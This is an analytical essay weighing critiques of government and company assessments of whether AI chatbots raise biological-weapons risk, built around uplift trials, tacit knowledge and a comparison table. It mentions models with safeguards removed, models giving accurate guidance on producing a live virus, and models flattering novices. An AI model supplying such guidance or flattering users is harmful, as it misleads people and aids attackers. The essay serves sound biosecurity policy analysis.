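Some critics think fears about AI and biological weapons are mostly hype, and others think safety assessments play down the danger. Nearly all of them write about the research, the companies' tests or the press coverage, and few criticize the wording of the official reports themselves. Readers therefore mostly have to infer whether the reports overstate the risk from criticism of the underlying evidence.

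The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collects responses from more than 20 specialists to the UK government's discussion paper of October 2023 and to the speech in which Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, presented it. Only Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, discussed the passage on biology specifically. She welcomed the government's framing and said the risks in the paper were "not over-hyped", though she thought frontier models posed less of a risk at the time than models built for specific tasks in biology. She had also co-written the NTI report that the government cited six times, so she was partly endorsing its use of her own work.

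Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, criticised Sunak's speech, complaining that "emotive claims" about terrorism, chemical weapons and human extinction distracted people from harms that were already happening. But nobody in the collection questioned the discussion paper's judgement that the impact on biological risk was "still limited", even though the paper gave no source for it.

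A weakness in a study counts against a report that cites it only if the report ignores that weakness. The official reports acknowledge most of the weaknesses critics have found, though often several pages away from the claims they affect.

### Studies without an internet baseline

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn followed up the paper's citations on biological risk and applied two tests to the evidence. Under the "principle of substitution", a language model adds to the danger only if people can't easily get the same information from the internet, textbooks or videos. Under the "blocker principle", a lack of that information must be a significant part of what stops people from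 making a weapon.

1a3orn concluded that the citations ultimately relied on statements by Anthropic and one experiment without a control group, the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues. Defenders of the policy paper replied that it was about "forthcoming models", so weak evidence about 2023 chatbots didn't refute it. 1a3orn partly agreed, but pointed out that the paper based recommendations for the present on claims about models that might be a long way off.

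A follow-up experiment by Gopal and colleagues (2023), which used an open model with its safeguards removed, also had no web-search group. After critics pointed this out, the researchers agreed that the experiment did not show that the open models of the time made bioterrorism more likely, but said they were worried about later models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of objection into a checklist. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend itself against any new risk, and state the assumptions. They applied the checklist to seven studies, each about a different misuse of open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six, including the one by Gopal and colleagues. They added that an incomplete study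 isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models add risk.

Peppin and colleagues made the same objection to the classroom exercise in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, where they describe it as three groups of three or four students. The UK government had pointed out the same gap in 2023. The objection counts most against the January 2025 edition, which used the exercise to compare chatbots with the internet. The 2026 edition relies on a controlled study instead.

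Peppin and colleagues also overstated their case. They wrote in a table caption that every study comparing language models with the internet found a "non-significant increase in risk". But RAND's estimate was slightly below zero, and the table lists the significance of one of Anthropic's results as unclear. They concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk, although the trials were too small to rule out a meaningful increase. RAND (2024) recommended more sensitive tests in future, with more models, more researchers and less unhelpful variation.

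They also cite a US advisory body, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they gave no information that wasn't already on the internet. Public information can still be hard to find or understand, which weakens this argument. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who co-wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a stark difference between typing a question and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces yourself.

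### Company tests that outsiders cannot check

In 2023 Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. It concluded that models without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with internet access alone. It wrote that the effect was probably small at the time, but that the risk might become real within two to three years. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn objected that Anthropic had published a conclusion without the data, so nobody outside the company could tell what "small" meant, or whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online.

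Peppin and colleagues found similar gaps in Anthropic's report on Claude 3, which mentions "minor uplift" but not the number of participants. They also noticed that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies in their table, those by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. Studies that share a contractor may miss the same things, so agreement among these three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

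1a3orn was right that outsiders could not check Anthropic's reasons, but they could check its forecast, which looks fairly good so far. The safeguards Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 and the gain it later measured in experts' written plans both fit the forecast. These are again the company's own judgements and tests, but the result of the UK AI Security Institute's trial of protocols also fits.

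Outsiders can also read a company's report too dismissively. In The Decoder's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* (2025), bioterrorism researchers wrote that OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1 concerned fairly trivial risks, such as helping an untrained person search a public genetic database faster. But OpenAI had based the rating on o1's ability to help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The researchers were more cautious in their broader conclusion, writing that "we simply do not know" whether new AI systems make a tangible difference to an untrained person.

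The official reports concede much of this in their main text. In January 2025 Bengio also wrote that "testing is often prohibited" because the weapons are so dangerous. But the objection still holds for the executive summary of the 2026 edition, which prominently features the companies' precautions and does not mention who ran the tests.

### Does a good plan lead to a weapon?

Peppin and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages. Somebody has to form the intention, choose a biological idea, turn it into data such as a genetic sequence, make a living agent from the data, grow and test it, and release it. Most studies of chatbots test only the early, written stages. Peppin and colleagues found no study that linked better information to success at the later stages, and they recommended that researchers analyse the whole chain.

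Specialists in biological weapons have a historical reason for the same view. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) point out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that living organisms evolve and react to small differences in handling, so developing weapons from them requires a long process of trial and error. They consider the skill to handle pathogens a greater barrier than obtaining materials. They argue that if the work were simple, more states and terrorist groups would have managed it.

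The reports also acknowledge most of this. The main exceptions are the January 2025 claim that AI was already "helping novices" and the 2026 executive summary, which leaves out skill.

How much this objection reduces the risk depends on how the stages combine. 1a3orn treats difficulty as a total, so if missing knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of it, a chatbot can remove only that 0.1%. This describes a project well if every step takes time and nobody gets stuck, but poorly if some people fail at each step.

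Suppose 20% of beginners can work out a correct procedure for growing yeast, and 10% of those can carry it out, so 2% succeed overall. If a chatbot raises the share with a correct procedure to 40%, the overall success rate doubles to 4%, even though bench work is still the harder step. The gain is only 2 percentage points, and it would be smaller if the people who needed the chatbot were also worse at bench work. Both sides can therefore be right about the same result, because a small absolute increase can be a large relative one.

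In *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduces a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give other reasons for testing knowledge. They argue that automated and outsourced laboratory work may lower the practical barriers, and that some knowledge helps people get round those barriers. Someone who knows of a more dangerous agent could also do more damage if everything else went to plan. These are reasons to keep measuring knowledge, but a high score is still not a measure of practical ability.

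### The case that the risk is understated

In their June 2025 preprint, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments give false reassurance. They say the assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They also say existing benchmarks miss the help AI gives both to non-experts and to people who already have skills. RAND published the paper, although RAND's own 2024 exercise had found no uplift.

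Part of the argument over tacit knowledge is about how to define it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, explains that Brent and McKelvey use the term for knowledge that people can't easily put into words. They divide laboratory know-how into separate abilities and ask whether a model could describe each one. On their definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once someone puts it into words, so the 2026 edition's statement that AI can now provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'" is almost a contradiction.

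The risk depends partly on how much of what a beginner lacks can be written down. Götting suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because it consists of more scattered facts than anyone can hold in mind without years of experience, whereas a language model can hold them all. That could explain the models' high scores on troubleshooting tests, but a model's knowledge would not give a beginner steady hands.

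Brent and McKelvey tested their argument in conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Peppin and colleagues, writing about models of the same period, had seen no immediate risk. The two papers disagreed mainly because Brent and McKelvey assessed what a model can write, while Peppin and colleagues looked for a difference between people with and without access to a model.

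Like the classroom exercise, such conversations can't show uplift without a comparison, and an expert who holds them knows which questions to ask.

### Does the Norwegian case apply to biology?

Brent and McKelvey take their historical evidence from the case of a Norwegian far-right terrorist with no formal scientific training who built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he learned mostly from online sources, obtained what he needed, chose between alternatives and solved a series of unexpected problems, keeping notes as he went. Brent and McKelvey claim that this work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

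The case is good evidence that someone without formal training can complete a difficult technical project. It also shows the value of persistence, which short trials with volunteers don't measure well. But one success can't show how often such attempts succeed, because people who fail rarely leave a record.

Comparing processes by their complexity may also miss how predictable they are. A chemical process with many steps can still behave much the same way each time, but Lentzos and colleagues stress that living material does not. In the yeast example, a student may wait two days to learn that a plate has failed and then be unable to tell whether contamination, temperature or a bad starting culture was to blame, which makes written advice less useful.

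Hong and colleagues' trial is a more direct test than any comparison with explosives. Nine of its 153 novices completed the central tasks. This partly supports Brent and McKelvey, since a few beginners evidently can do such work without an apprenticeship. However, five of the nine had no AI, and all of them had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find.

The Norwegian case has the same limitation as evidence about AI, because the bomber had no chatbot. AI can add much to the risk only if written guidance is enough for success and is hard to get without AI. The case supports the first condition but counts against the second. If a determined amateur could learn what he needed from the web in 2011, the web may be enough for determined amateurs in general, and AI would then add little.

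The 2026 edition only partly answers the objection. Bengio and colleagues accept that models have some practical know-how, but the sources they cite on the remaining barriers don't test whether a current chatbot weakens those barriers.

### Which side do the controlled trials favour?

The results of controlled trials are more mixed than either side suggests. The table groups the main trials published by mid-2026 according to type of user and task.

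| User | Written or computer work | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Clear gains in two trials (UK AI Security Institute; *LLM Novice Uplift*); a mild gain in one (Anthropic, March 2025), not shown to be significant | No significant gain in two trials (the Los Alamos pilot; Hong and colleagues) |
| Some training, or mixed teams | No significant gain in three trials (RAND; OpenAI's students; Esvelt) | No trial |
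| Experts | Gains in two trials (Anthropic, 2025 and 2026), significant in the later one; no significant gain in one (OpenAI, 2024) | No trial |

The table contains 11 comparisons from 10 trials, because OpenAI tested both students and experts. RAND's exercise is not listed under novices, because its least experienced teams had no comparison group. The table also leaves out some company trials, such as those for Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3. Meta said it had run a trial with novices for Llama 4 but did not publish the results, so the published trials may not be a fair sample.

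Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked people trained in biology to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, a subject outside their experience. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The group with language models did slightly worse, though not significantly, partly because false statements by the models misled them. Esvelt co-founded SecureBio and had worked with Anthropic on evaluations, so he had no obvious reason to want the models to look useless, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

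People with some training seem to benefit least, probably because the trials that tested them are older. All three trials in that row date from March 2025 or earlier, while the clear gains for novices and experts come from trials published in December 2025 or later. The newer trials used better models, and some of the older ones used models that refused dangerous questions. Nobody has published a comparison of all three types of user with the same model and task.

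Recent trials support the view that earlier assessments understated how much AI helps with written work. The null results of 2024 no longer describe current models. But these gains don't mean that the written plans would work. In Anthropic's trial of March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The two trials of novices in a laboratory favour the sceptics, though not decisively, because neither had enough participants to rule out a large effect. There is no controlled evidence on experts in a laboratory, which is a serious gap because experts are the most able to turn a better plan into results. All three comparisons of experts on written work come from companies that sell the models.

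### What the two sides disagree about

One disagreement is over what AI should be compared with. Most trials compare it with the internet without AI, but 1a3orn asks about a person who also has textbooks and academic journals. A patient attacker could even take a biology course. AI would add less compared with these alternatives, at least for people with years to spare. Web search is the fairer baseline for people who want results in weeks, but it is changing because search engines now put AI-written answers above their links. Researchers can block these answers in a trial, but they will then be comparing AI with an internet that most people no longer use.

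The two sides also worry about different users. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They present the figure as reassuring, although one of their sources is Esvelt's 2022 testimony to the US Senate, in which he warned about the spread of pandemic agents. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks are extremely rare. This suggests that very few people with the skills want to use them for attacks.

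The rarity of attacks is less reassuring if most people who want to cause mass harm don't have the skills. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that AI could give "malicious (but otherwise average) people" the ability they lack. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* similarly warns that AI may turn amateurs into capable attackers, now that models outperform most virologists on a troubleshooting test. Past attacks by trained people are little guide to what would happen if amateurs gained that ability. However, the laboratory trials have not yet found that novices can use the models' troubleshooting ability.

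Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Transformer also reports that, in developers' recent tests, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor judgement. The 2026 edition therefore gives too little attention to skilled users by concentrating on novices in its most prominent sentence. Brent and McKelvey have a stronger case on this point than on tacit knowledge, although much of the evidence supporting them appeared after the edition's cut-off.

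Evidence won't settle which side should have to prove its case. Peppin and colleagues begin their conclusion with Carl Sagan's remark that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, while Wheeler told the Science Media Centre that governments shouldn't wait for evidence of harm. Peppin and colleagues still wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, but they asked for better studies before governments act on the claims.

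Researchers could test how well a written plan predicts laboratory success. The trials so far have measured writing in one set of people and laboratory work in another. A better trial would have the same participants write a protocol for a harmless task and then carry it out, some with AI and some with only the internet. If the people with better protocols also got better results, the large gains in written plans would be a useful warning about practical ability. If they didn't, officials would have good reason to give those gains much less weight. The trial should include trained biologists as well as novices, since a plan may predict success only for people who already know how to follow it.
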